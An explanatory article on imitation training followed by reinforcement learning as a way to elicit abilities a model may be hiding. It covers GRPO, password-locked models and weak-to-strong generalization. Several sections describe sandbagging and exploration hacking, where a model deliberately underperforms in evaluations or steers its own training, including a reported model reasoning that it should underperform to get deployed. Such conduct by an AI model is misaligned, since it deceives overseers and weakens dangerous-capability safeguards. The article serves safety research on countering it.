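# Training on demonstrations first, then by reinforcement, to get more from a model than the demonstrations show

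## Why a model might never show an ability, and the two-stage remedy

Imitation training followed by reinforcement learning is a common way to teach an AI model a task. In the first stage, the model learns to copy recorded examples of the task. In the second, it makes its own attempts, a scoring rule grades them, and training makes the better attempts more likely. Developers have used this combination to get strong performance from game-playing programs and, more recently, from language models that reason before they answer. AI safety researchers have also proposed using it to bring out abilities that a model has but does not show. It is not obvious whether the two stages would draw out more ability than the examples contain, or only as much.

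### Two ways to change a policy

A language model takes in text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. It writes by drawing one token after another, so in effect it gives a probability to every complete answer. Researchers call such a rule a policy and write it π(o | q), the probability of output o given question q. For the question "What is 17 × 24?", a policy might put 70% on answers that end in 408, 20% on answers that end in 398, and 10% on all others. The description also fits models that use tools. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) treats the conversation so far as the situation and the next tool call or final answer as the move.

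Imitation training, which engineers usually call supervised fine-tuning, needs demonstrations, which are recorded examples of a person or another model doing the task. Each update raises the probability of the demonstrated output and makes no use of what the model would have written by itself. If a demonstration shows 17 × 24 worked out as 17 × 20 plus 17 × 4, the model becomes more likely to write that working, and similar working for similar questions.

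Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model to multiply without showing it how. The model writes several answers to a question, a program gives 1 to each right answer and 0 to each wrong one, and the update raises the probability of the answers that scored 1. The outputs the model tries are its exploration.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes imitation and RL with a single formula, in which a coefficient sets how strongly each update changes the log-probability of an output. In imitation, the outputs come from a fixed dataset and the coefficient is always 1. In RL, the current model generates the outputs, and the coefficient depends on the reward.

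If a model might be hiding something, it matters a lot where the outputs used to train it come from. Julian Stastny and Buck Shlegeris, in Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* (May 2025), call examples "on-policy" if the model in training produced them and "off-policy" if they came from elsewhere, such as from people or other models. On-policy data usually works better, and the Go program AlphaGo reached superhuman play by training on it, but the model in training controls what that data contains.

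### RL cannot reinforce what the model never tries

The algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* introduced, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), makes the problem easy to see. For each question it samples a group of G answers, gives each a reward r, and computes an "advantage" for answer i:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. DeepSeek's report on its reasoning models, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), gives a group size of 16. If only one of the 16 answers is right, the model still has plenty to learn from, because the mean reward is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is about 0.24, which gives the right answer an advantage of about +3.9 and each wrong answer about −0.26.

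If none of the answers is right, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the question. (Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.) GRPO compares answers only with others in the same group, so it doesn't penalize 16 equally bad answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) observes more generally that a group adds almost nothing to the update when most of its answers get the same score, however many were wrong. When every advantage is zero, as Jang and colleagues point out, the only term left in the objective is a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model, which gives no information about the task.

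RL can miss a good strategy if the model uses it too rarely. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which went straight to RL with no imitation stage, trained for 10,400 steps with 512 sampled answers per step, or about 5.3 million answers. A strategy that the policy used once in a million answers would have appeared about five times in the whole run. At once in a billion, it would almost certainly never have appeared, so even a large reward could not have made it more common.

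The probability is often this low simply because good strategies for some tasks are hard to find. AI safety researchers worry that a model could also keep it low on purpose.

### Holding back, in tests and in training

Sandbagging is deliberately performing below one's ability. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematical research and told it that it would not be deployed if it got more than 50% of its answers right. The model scored worse than it did without that instruction, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform.

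Exploration hacking extends this to training. Jang and colleagues define it as an agent strategically altering its exploration during RL to influence the outcome. Their formal definition requires that the model be able to produce the outputs the developer wants to reinforce, but that its policy give them extremely low probability on some non-negligible part of the training questions.

Stastny and Shlegeris give the example of a model that came across an undiscovered security flaw in Linux while training on its source code. Its developers then use RL to reward it for breaking into Linux machines. If the model reliably avoids mentioning the flaw, no sampled attempt uses it, so training never reinforces its use. This is easy for the model because it already knows which action would earn the reward, and that action is so unlike the others that random variation in sampling will not produce it.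 Avoiding the rewarded action is much harder when the model does not know what works. Even then, it could still settle on one of ten plausible approaches and never try the rest, so the model would never learn which is best and training could not reinforce it.

Genuine inability can look the same, with low scores and a flat reward curve. As heuristics for separating the two, Jang and colleagues ask whether a similar prompt or a small change to the model's weights brings the ability out. Neuropsychologists have long used another test to catch people feigning impairment. Someone who does not know the answers to a four-option test will score about 25% by guessing, and scoring well below that requires knowing the right answers in order to avoid them. This test seems not to catch small language models. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) reports that when told to underperform, they favoured certain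 answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answer.

Reward hacking is a separate problem. A model that hacks its reward scores well without doing the task as intended, and it may do so unintentionally. Exploration hacking is deliberate, and in most forms the model gives up reward. In one form, though, it still earns high reward but tries only the high-scoring outputs that also preserve some behaviour it favours.

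The form of underperformance that matters most for the two-stage remedy lies between total refusal and full effort. Jang and colleagues describe a model that lets its score rise during training, so that the run looks healthy, and then holds it level well below what the model could reach.

So far, exploration hacking has been more predicted than observed. It was rare when Jang and colleagues told leading models only that they were in RL training. Large effects, such as a fall in accuracy of up to about 58 percentage points for Gemini 3.0 Pro, required heavy prompting that included a ready-made strategy for underperforming. Jang and colleagues conclude that the models of the time did not explore this way spontaneously. That conclusion fits less well with their test of 12 models that found the information about training in files they were reading. There, a judge model classed 17.9% of attempts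 as exploration hacking even in the condition with the fewest hints.

### Why a withheld ability matters

AI companies and government institutes test whether new models could help with dangerous activities such as building biological weapons or carrying out cyberattacks, and companies tie their safeguards to the results. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) warns that a model that sandbags such a test could go into use with weaker safeguards than it needs, without anyone knowing the risk. RL is supposed to make the tests more reliable. If a dangerous ability does not appear even after training aimed directly at it, the developer has a better argument that the ability is absent, but exploration hacking would undermine that argument.

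The other main concern is work that people want AI to do well, above all research on making AI safe. A model whose goals conflict with its developers' would have a reason to do this research badly. Stastny and Shlegeris distinguish between hiding an ability the model already has and deliberately failing to learn a new one. Hiding is the concern in tests of dangerous abilities, while in safety research the concern is more that the model never becomes as good as it could. They are less worried about a model deliberately failing to learn, because a model that has not yet found the good actions will struggle to avoid them.

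### The remedy

Stastny and Shlegeris treat training, rather than detection, as the main defence against sandbagging, because they are pessimistic about getting conclusive evidence of it and about doing anything useful with that evidence. The task is then elicitation, which means getting a model to show an ability it has, whether or not anyone can prove that it was hiding the ability.

Ryan Greenblatt described the basic version of the remedy in March 2025, in Redwood Research's *Notes on countermeasures for exploration hacking (aka sandbagging)*. Before RL begins, developers train the model to imitate high-quality human examples of the same kind of task, so that it "has to explore into strategies which are at least as good" as those in the examples.

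The GRPO arithmetic shows why training on demonstrations first should help. Suppose a model uses a good strategy in one in a billion answers, and imitation raises that to 30%. The chance that a group of 16 answers contains the strategy at least once is then 99.7%. Whenever some answers in the group use it and others do worse, the strategy gets a positive advantage and becomes more common. To stay below the level of the examples, the model would have to stop using a strategy that imitation has just made common, even though the reward favors it.

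Greenblatt presents this as an incomplete answer. People would find it very hard to write the long chains of reasoning that current models produce, and it is unclear how good the human examples must be to force exploration. The method could also fail for more mundane reasons. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* mentions that imitation may need more examples than anyone has, and that a model may do a task better by nonhuman methods than by copying people.

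The imitation stage has two names that sound like opposites. It is called a "warm start" because RL then begins from a policy that already has some successes to reinforce. The DeepSeek-R1 report calls the examples for the same stage "cold-start data", and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) follows it with "cold-start supervised fine-tuning". "Cold start" originally meant the problem that the examples were meant to solve. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) uses the phrase for the unstable early phase of RL, which DeepSeek eased by first fine-tuning on thousands of worked examples. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) applies "cold start" to R1-Zero, even though R1-Zero had no imitation stage.

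### The argument in four premises

Greenblatt's proposal promises performance at least as good as the examples. The more ambitious hope is that a warm start followed by RL will draw out something better, even from a model that was holding back. That hope rests on four premises:

1. Imitation sets a floor. After the first stage the model performs at roughly the demonstration level, meaning the average score of the demonstrations.
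2. RL can climb above the floor.
3. A model that was holding back does not keep back what lies above the floor.
4. The reward can recognise work that is better than the demonstrations.

Any of these could fail. Demonstrations provide a reliable baseline only if the model actually learns to do what they show. Reinforcement might not raise performance above that baseline, because the imitation stage could interfere. DeepSeek skipped that stage for R1-Zero on the hypothesis that human patterns of reasoning limit what a model explores.

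The premise about holding back matters only if the model is hiding something, but then it matters a great deal. For example, a model might be able to beat any grandmaster at chess but hide this. If its developers train it on the games of club players and then apply RL, the model could play like a club player from then on and never try a stronger move. Its results would rise to club level and stay there, just as they would for a model that had reached its limit.

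In chess, the reward keeps working above the level of the demonstrations, because a stronger player wins more games whether or not anyone understands the moves. A research proposal has no objective result like a win, so people or models have to grade it. If they cannot tell an excellent proposal from a good one, both get the same score, and GRPO does not reinforce the excellent one more than the other.

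## What it means to surpass the demonstrations

A set of demonstrations has no single level of quality. Suppose three engineers write ten programs each, spending an hour on every one, and a grader marks each program out of 100. A model that learns from these thirty programs could go on to surpass any of four standards:

- The average demonstration, say 40 points.
- The best single demonstration, say 65 points, from an hour when everything went well for one engineer.
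- The demonstrator's full ability, say 75 points, which the best engineer would average with a week for each program instead of an hour.
- Everything any demonstrator could do, say 85 points. This gives each task to whichever engineer would do it best with a week to spend.

In the argument's first premise, the floor is the average demonstration, which is the easiest of these to beat. A model that averaged 50 points would surpass it without writing any program the engineers couldn't have written, while a model that averaged 90 would be beyond the reach of all three.

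### The model's own ceiling

All four standards concern the demonstrators, but elicitation aims at the model's hidden ceiling, the score it reaches when it is not holding back. Nobody knows this score for an ordinary model, so researchers build models whose ceiling they know. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to imitate a strong model when the prompt contains a password and a much weaker one when it doesn't. The score with the password serves as the hidden ceiling, and an elicitation method has to reach it without the password.

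Greenblatt and colleagues distinguish exhibiting an ability from possessing it. A model exhibits an ability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the ability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A prompt is reasonable only if it does not supply the ability itself. For example, a prompt may ask the model to translate like a professional, but it may not include a French–English dictionary.

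Take an invented locked model that scores 10% without its password and 80% with it. Its developers have demonstrations that score 40% on average. After imitation and RL, the model scores 72%, which beats the demonstrations by 32 points. Two fractions put that in proportion:

$$\text{share of the hidden gap recovered} = \frac{\text{final} - \text{locked}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{locked}} = \frac{72 - 10}{80 - 10} = \frac{62}{70} \approx 89\%$$

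$$\text{share recovered above the demonstrations} = \frac{\text{final} - \text{demonstrations}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{demonstrations}} = \frac{72 - 40}{80 - 40} = \frac{32}{40} = 80\%$$

A model can recover a large part of the hidden gap without surpassing its demonstrations. If the model had stopped at 40%, it would have recovered 43% of the gap but only matched the demonstrations. Someone who saw only the 43% might wrongly credit RL with a partial success.

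Now suppose the demonstrations come from experts who score 90%. Even if the model recovers its full ability, it reaches only 80%, so it has no withheld ability above the level of the demonstrations to draw out. This happens in real experiments. For their coding task, Greenblatt and colleagues kept only problems that GPT-4 had solved and used GPT-4's solutions as the high-quality demonstrations. The demonstrations therefore scored 100%, and no model could have surpassed them.

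### Revealing an ability or teaching it

When a score rises from 10% to 72%, training may have revealed an ability the model already had or taught it a new one. People who test models for dangerous abilities need to distinguish between the two. Suppose a model does badly on a test of carrying out cyberattacks, then does well after training on a thousand worked examples. If it had the ability all along, the original score was falsely reassuring, because a user might find a prompt that brings the ability out. If the examples taught it the ability, the model really was less dangerous before training, and the new score shows what it could do if someone had the examples and the means to train it. That is still a serious risk when a company publishes a model's weights, but it requires different safeguards.

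Taylor and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to identify locked models by training each suspect on a single correct demonstration, which they hoped would reveal a lot of hidden ability without teaching much. The training brought out the full hidden performance of the locked models, but it also added 10 points to one model's score on a set of science questions, though that model had no hidden ability. On tic-tac-toe, most models rose to nearly 100%, but the opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by repeating the demonstrated moves.

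In the oddest case, a locked model gained about 35 points on a set of hacking challenges, although its password raised its score by only 13. By the first formula above, it recovered about 270% of its hidden gap. Either the password left some of the ability locked, or the training added something that the unlocked model did not normally show. The score with the password is therefore only an estimate of the ceiling, and a model can score higher after training.

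Another clue is how often the model already succeeded before RL. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each try, its chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has about a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 tries. If RL then raises its success rate on a single try to 70%, it has mostly made an existing success more frequent. If the model had failed in all of many thousands of samples before RL, it would be more plausible that RL taught it something new.

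Guessing inflates pass@k. On a question with four options, 16 random guesses will include the right answer 99% of the time. Pass@k before training also does not measure the most a locked model can do, because the model can have a very low pass@k on problems it could easily solve with its password.

### How imitation alone can beat its source

Imitation alone can sometimes surpass the demonstrations without RL, either because the demonstrators' errors cancel out or because the model fails to copy those errors.

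Three chess players might each play the best move in a position 40% of the time and otherwise blunder, each with a different blunder. A model that copies them equally would give the best move a probability of 40% and each blunder 20%. Its play would then depend on the temperature, a setting that controls how closely its choices follow its probabilities. At a temperature of 1, it would play the best move 40% of the time, as the players do. Near 0, it would almost always pick the most likely move, which is the best one, as if the players had voted.

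Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked this out formally. They say that a model transcends its experts when its average reward is higher than that of the best expert:

$$R(\hat{f}) > \max_i R(f_i)$$

Transcendence is a stricter standard than beating the average demonstration, but it compares averages, so the model does not have to beat the best expert's best single game. Zhang and colleagues prove that perfect imitation at a temperature of 1 cannot meet this standard if the experts all answer the same mix of questions. The model's policy is then the average of the experts' policies, so its reward is the average of their rewards, which cannot exceed the highest of them. Lowering the temperature makes transcendence possible, provided that the model's most likely answers earn a higher average reward than the best expert's answers.

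They tested this on chess by training small models on human games from the website Lichess, with a cap on the players' ratings. The training data contained only moves and results, so the models had to learn the rules from those. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500. Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. The lower temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, and by more than 5 in some positions.

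A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in these players' moves and suggest that this is why. A player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes scattered mistakes, but a 1500 player does not resemble a 2000 player in the same way. Zhang and colleagues also say that their results give no evidence of a model finding solutions that a human expert could not.

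In a follow-up, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, some of the same researchers tested a higher standard (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). They invented a world of fictional facts and trained models on text from simulated experts with different gaps in their knowledge. With 100 experts who each had a random 20% of the facts right, a model answered over 80% of questions correctly. When experts wrote mostly about what they knew, models came close to perfect accuracy even though each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. Pooling knowledge in this way can help a model surpass any individual demonstrator, but not the demonstrators' combined knowledge.

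To test this, Abreu and colleagues asked questions that required joining two facts when no single expert knew both. Accuracy was 34%, against 20% for a simple baseline, and it rose above 60% when the model wrote out the intermediate step. So a model trained by imitation can answer questions that no single demonstrator could, at least when the answer combines facts that different demonstrators supplied.

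### Strong models that copy weak ones badly

The errors of a single demonstrator cannot cancel against anyone else's, but a stronger model may still fail to reproduce them. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI as an analogy for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They trained large models from the GPT-4 family on answers from much smaller ones, and measured the "performance gap recovered":

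$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

This matches the share recovered above the demonstrations in the invented example. The ceiling here is the strong model's score after training on correct answers, so it may reflect some ability the model learned from that training.

The students nearly always beat their supervisors, but by very different amounts. On 22 language tasks, they recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered over half. On chess puzzles, the smallest supervisors produced almost no gain. On predicting which chatbot answer people would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap.

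Burns and colleagues argue that the supervisor only needs to elicit what the strong model already knows, not teach it the task. Their clearest evidence comes from image recognition. They froze a strong vision model that had been trained without labels and fitted a linear classifier on top of it, using labels from a weak model that was right 56.6% of the time. The classifier reached 64.2% accuracy, compared with 74.9% when fitted on correct labels, so it recovered about 42% of the performance gap (PGR). The frozen model could not learn new visual features, so the gain came from features it already had. Language models are a less clear case because their original training text includes a lot of competent human work, which Burns and colleagues warn could make human-level abilities easier to elicit than superhuman ones.

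The gain also depends on which mistakes the supervisor makes. When Burns and colleagues replaced a weak model's errors with the same number of random ones, the student could not predict them and became far more accurate than its labels. It improved very little when it could reproduce the supervisor's errors exactly. In an extreme test, they put the supervisor's answer in every prompt, and the average performance gap recovered (PGR) fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. Longer training can also reduce the gain. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, accuracy often rose at first and then fell as the student learned the supervisor's mistakes.

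Later work has tried to explain and strengthen the effect. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) attributes part of it to the student having too few examples to reproduce its teacher exactly, even when the two are equally powerful. *Trust Functions* (2026) trains a small network to predict which of the weak model's answers are right, and keeps only the answers predicted to be right. In tests on world knowledge, quantitative reasoning and strategy games, training on the kept answers matched training on correct answers and sometimes beat it.

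The largest reported gain came from AI agents. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 on a set of chat preferences. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 after five more days. The agents' best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, but one of their top methods gave no significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the full account of the experiment, Wen, Qiu and colleagues suspect that they failed to get a strong enough signal from the larger model. They add that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents worked with.

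Most of this evidence comes from short answers, often a choice between two options. A student might copy a weak supervisor's style of reasoning more easily than its scattered wrong answers. But Greenblatt and colleagues found a similar pattern with longer outputs: locked models trained on a weaker model's solutions outperformed that model but stayed below their own ceilings.

If a model outscores its demonstrations after RL, some of the gain may already have been there after the imitation stage. An experiment therefore needs to measure the score after both stages to show how much RL added.

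### Errors that every demonstrator makes

Suppose the three chess players all favor the same blunder. The model then gives it a probability of 60% and, at a low temperature, plays it almost every time. This makes the model worse than the players it copied, who found the best move 40% of the time.

Shared errors like this are common. Abreu and colleagues point out that non-experts often have the same misconceptions about a subject, so their majority vote can be wrong. Having several AI models write the demonstrations may not help much either, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that different models' mistakes are becoming more similar.

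Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove for a simplified setting that even a strong student improves at first and then stalls at a level set by its supervisor's bias, meaning the errors that do not average out. More examples from the same source would repeat the bias. Correcting a blunder that every player makes requires information from outside the demonstrations, such as who won the game.

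## The floor that imitation sets

The argument's first premise is that a model performs at roughly the demonstration level after imitation training. If this is true of a model that was holding back, imitation training alone brings out some of the ability it withheld. The reason to believe the premise is that the imitation loss penalizes a model that rules out what the demonstrators did.

### From a low loss to a minimum success rate

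For a question x with a demonstrated answer y, the imitation loss is −log π(y | x). The loss is 6.9 if the model gives the demonstrated answer a probability of one in a thousand, 20.7 if the probability is one in a billion, and infinite if it is zero. A model therefore cannot fit the demonstrations well if it almost never does what the demonstrators commonly do.

Even a perfect copy has some loss, because demonstrators don't always answer the same way. What matters is the excess over that minimum, which mathematicians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D. To turn it into a statement about success, sort all answers into successes and failures. Sorting discards information, so it cannot make the two policies look more different than they are. If the demonstrators succeed at rate s and the model at rate p, then

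$$s \log\frac{s}{p} + (1-s)\log\frac{1-s}{1-p} \;\le\; D$$

The left side grows without limit as p approaches zero. Suppose the demonstrators succeed half the time. If the model's excess loss is 0.5 per answer, it must succeed at least 10% of the time. If the excess is 2, it must succeed at least about 0.5% of the time. These rates are averages over all questions, so the model could still fail every time on some of them.

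D adds up over the tokens of an answer, so the bound can become useless for long answers. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, prove that imitation can work better than D suggests. They measure coverage by the share of demonstrated answers that the model is at least N times less likely to give than the demonstrators are. A model that gives many demonstrated answers far too little probability fits the training data noticeably worse than a faithful copy would, so training that finds the best fit will not produce it. This argument does not require a small total loss, and the resulting bound does not depend explicitly on length. When Chen and colleagues trained models on a graph-reasoning task, the excess loss rose in proportion to answer length, but coverage at the end of training did not change with length.

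The proof assumes that some setting of the model's weights reproduces the demonstrators' policy, and that training finds the best fit. Chen and colleagues show that length can matter again when the model is trained by ordinary gradient descent in a single pass over the data. Coverage can get worse late in training while the loss is still falling, which is one reason not to imitate for too long.

Even if the theory holds, imitation sets the floor at what demonstrators commonly do rather than the best they have ever done, because rare behaviour may not appear in the data. If demonstrators use a brilliant strategy in one answer out of 1,000, a set of 200 demonstrations has an 82% chance of not containing it, and a model that fits those 200 perfectly could give the strategy no probability.

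A low loss can also hide frequent failures. A model that copies the demonstrators perfectly in half of its attempts and ruins the other half has an excess loss of at most log 2, or 0.69, for the whole answer. Over 1,000 tokens, that is about 0.0007 per token, which is too small to notice on a loss curve. Developers can find the floor by sampling answers from the model and scoring them.

### The guarantee, and what a chess result would reveal

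Stastny and Shlegeris of Redwood Research state the premise as a guarantee with two limits. On inputs like those in the data, imitation elicits performance up to

$$\min(\text{level shown in the data},\ \text{model's ability to imitate it})$$

Training might remove the model's desire to hold back, or it might only teach the model that questions like these are a bad time to do so, or give it a reflex to answer them properly. In all three cases the model stops holding back on such questions, but it may still hold back on others.

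Their example is a model that may be hiding its strength at chess. Its developers train it on grandmasters' moves and then test how well it plays. If it still plays worse than a grandmaster, it probably never could play at that level, because the training would have brought that ability out. If it now plays like a grandmaster, it may be exactly that good or far better. The result gives only a lower bound on its strength, so an evaluator can't use it to rule out superhuman chess.

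The conclusion in the first case is only probable, because the developers might have had too few games or written them in a notation that suits the model badly. Stastny and Shlegeris also don't count on the model doing better than its demonstrations, as the strong student models of Burns and colleagues often did. They think relying on this would be dangerous if the model is scheming.

The guarantee has some experimental support. Jang and colleagues found that training their locked models to imitate ordinary worked examples quickly restored the models' hidden abilities.

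### What the floor does for RL

The pass@k formula gives the chance that a group of 16 attempts contains at least one success. The table shows this chance for several success rates, along with the number of groups that would contain a success over 1,000 training steps. Each step has 32 groups, as in R1-Zero's training.

| Success chance per attempt | Chance of a success in a group of 16 | Groups with a success in 1,000 steps |
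|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0016% | 0.5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.16% | 51 |
| 1% | 15% | about 4,750 |
| 5% | 56% | about 17,900 |
| 30% | 99.7% | about 31,900 |

If the model succeeds once in a million attempts, only about 1.6 groups of attempts in 100,000 contain a success, so RL has almost no successes to learn from. At a 5% success rate, more than half of the groups contain one. Most of the benefit comes from this first increase, which makes groups with a success about 35,000 times as common, while going from 5% to 30% doesn't even double them. A mediocre imitation stage may therefore be enough for RL to start working.

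Groups of attempts with no success are common even when nobody suspects a model of holding back. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, 32 attempts at each problem in a standard mathematics set. It failed all 32 on more than half of the problems.

But the arithmetic applies to each strategy separately. For a model trained on club players' games, a withheld grandmaster move can stay in the top row of the table.

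### Mistakes that compound

Demonstrations show what an expert does in the situations an expert gets into. One mistake can put a model in a situation that isn't in the data, where it is more likely to make another. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classic statement of this problem, which Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier. If a model errs with probability ε per step in the expert's situations, its expected number of mistakes over T steps can be as high as T²ε.

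On a task of 100 steps with an error rate of 0.1% per step, the model would make an average of 0.1 mistakes per run if errors were independent. If instead the first error makes every later step wrong, about 10% of runs fail, on average with about half their steps left. That makes roughly 5 mistakes per run, within the bound of 10. On a task of thousands of steps, the floor could be far below the demonstration level even though the model copies each step almost perfectly.

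Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger. The model attempts the task, an expert records what they would have done in each situation the model reached, and the model trains on these labels and all the earlier ones. Repeating this teaches the model to recover from its own mistakes. The extra loss then grows as uTε, where u is the most loss that a single mistake can add if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can usually recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra loss grows only in proportion to T. Ross and colleagues used DAgger to train programs to steer in a racing game and to play Super Mario Bros.

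A more recent analysis suggests that plain imitation is less fragile than this. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, point out that the older bounds come from counting wrong steps. Language models train on the log loss, which scores the whole sequence. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, they prove that the shortfall is at most of the order of

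$$\frac{R \log|\Pi|}{n}$$

where R is the largest total reward for the task, |Π| is the number of policies the model could represent, and n is the number of demonstrations. T does not appear, so if the total reward stays fixed, a longer task needs no more demonstrations. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the gap between imitator and expert did not grow with the length of the task. On text generation the results were similar but less clear-cut.

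The result requires a model that uses the same weights at every step, as language models do, and that can represent the expert's policy. The second condition is doubtful for human experts. A programmer's next edit may depend on an hour of thought that the record doesn't contain, and no model can reliably reproduce a decision that depends on information it isn't given. Missing reasoning might therefore be a reason to doubt that the floor holds for long tasks, though compounding errors are not a general reason to doubt it.

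### Reasoning that people cannot write down

Reasoning models write thousands of words of working before they answer, while a person's solution to the same problem may be half a page. Qu and colleagues tested what happens when a model imitates such solutions. They chose problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts. After RL alone, it solved 13.6% of them on a single try. After imitating full human solutions instead, it solved 2.0%, and its score on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, fell from 48.1% before any training to 33.9%.

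The model was limited by its ability to imitate the human solutions, not by their quality, since they were correct. Qu and colleagues report that long imitation training made the model memorize the solutions, while stopping early left it unable to write reliably in either its own style or the human one. Imitation followed by RL gave virtually no gain over RL alone.

*An empirical study of methods for SFTing opaque reasoning* tested training only a model's final answers and leaving its reasoning alone. The model was gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model instructed to underperform on Olympiad mathematics problems. A weaker model treated as trusted, gpt-4.1-nano, supplied answers to other tasks. When gpt-oss-20b wrote its own reasoning and was then trained on the weaker model's answers, its general ability got worse because the reasoning and the answers often disagreed. In one case, it planned to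 precompute a table of prime numbers, but the answer it had to copy used no such table. Removing the examples with disagreements removed most of the damage, but that would be hard to do if nobody could read the reasoning.

Training with the reasoning section left empty worked better. But the model reasons again when people use it, and a deliberately underperforming model could behave well without reasoning and badly with it. The recovery in these experiments is also weak evidence about deliberate sandbagging, because the instruction to underperform was in the system prompt and the training mostly made the model worse at following that prompt.

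### When the model's best method isn't human

People and models may also be good at a task for different reasons. Stastny and Shlegeris give the example of testing whether a model can hack as well as a person. The model trains on records of human hackers and still fails, but it might have succeeded by splitting the task up differently or reasoning in its own way. A model hiding its ability could hold back only on the parts of the task where methods that suit only AIs help most.

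A comment under Redwood Research's post connects this to an older argument that imitation reaches only the "intersection" of what the person and the AI can do, which may be much less than either can do alone. Suppose a person solves 60% of some geometry problems by drawing diagrams, and a model can solve 50% by working through hundreds of cases in algebra. If the model imitates the person by trying to reason as if it were looking at a diagram, it might solve only 15%. Its developers would be wrong to conclude that 15% was close to its limit.

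This is less of a problem in chess if the data contains only moves, because the model has to match the grandmaster's move but can use any method to find it. Demonstrations that include the reasoning help the model more, but they also restrict it more to one method. So a failure to imitate is better evidence of inability when the demonstrations don't specify the method.

### Working on the model's own attempts

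Several proposals keep most of the text in the model's own style and ask less of the demonstrator. Greenblatt suggests that people edit the model's attempts and train it on the edits. A person reads an attempt at a research task, finds the step where it goes wrong, rewrites that step, and lets the model continue from there. As in DAgger, the expert works on situations the model reaches itself, and doesn't have to write a whole chain of reasoning. But editors can only fix problems they notice, and if the model leaves out a good idea, there may be no wrong step to correct. The editor would have to think of the idea. Greenblatt lists as an open question whether edits work on reasoning models.

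Greenblatt also suggests feedback on subtasks. If a task has ten subtasks and the model completes each 25% of the time, it finishes the whole task with probability 0.25^10, or about one in a million, so it would almost never receive a reward for the final result. If a grader scores the first subtask separately, a group of 16 attempts has a 99% chance of including a success. Once the model does that subtask reliably, training can move on to the next. Feedback doesn't add new strategies, so it won't help with a subtask that the model always fails on purpose unless someone also supplies an example of doing it well. Stastny and Shlegeris suggest that a trusted model could do some subtasks, and that people could show how to divide up the work.

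### Starting from part of a solution

Another way to train better reasoning models is to show the model the beginning of a worked solution and let it finish. *QuestA* (2025) adds the partial solution to the question as a hint. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a second model write hints that respond to the first model's mistakes, and notes that a useful hint has to lead to reasoning the first model could plausibly have produced without the hint.

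POPE, a method from Qu and colleagues, gives the model the shortest opening of a human solution that lets it succeed at least once. Half of the training problems include this opening. RL rewards only the model's own continuation, so it never trains the model to reproduce the human text. All the scores below are for hard problems from the training set, which the model attempted without any help.

| Training | Solved on one try | Solved in 16 tries |
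|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% |
| Imitation of full human solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% |
| RL alone | 13.6% | 32.9% |
| RL with partial solutions | 15.5% | 42.5% |

RL alone produced most of the gain in the single-try score, and the partial solutions added only about 2 points. They added nearly 10 points to the share of problems solved in 16 tries, so they mainly helped the model solve problems it otherwise could not. They helped much more when the training set also contained 1,000 easier problems, as realistic training sets do. With that training set, RL with partial solutions scored 14.0% on one try, compared with 2.2% for RL alone.

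Qu and colleagues think that practice with a partial solution improves results without one because the model goes back over the opening steps as it reasons, and so learns to reach similar points by itself. To test this, they told the model not to repeat or refer to the partial solution. It then did better on problems that came with a partial solution and worse on problems that didn't.

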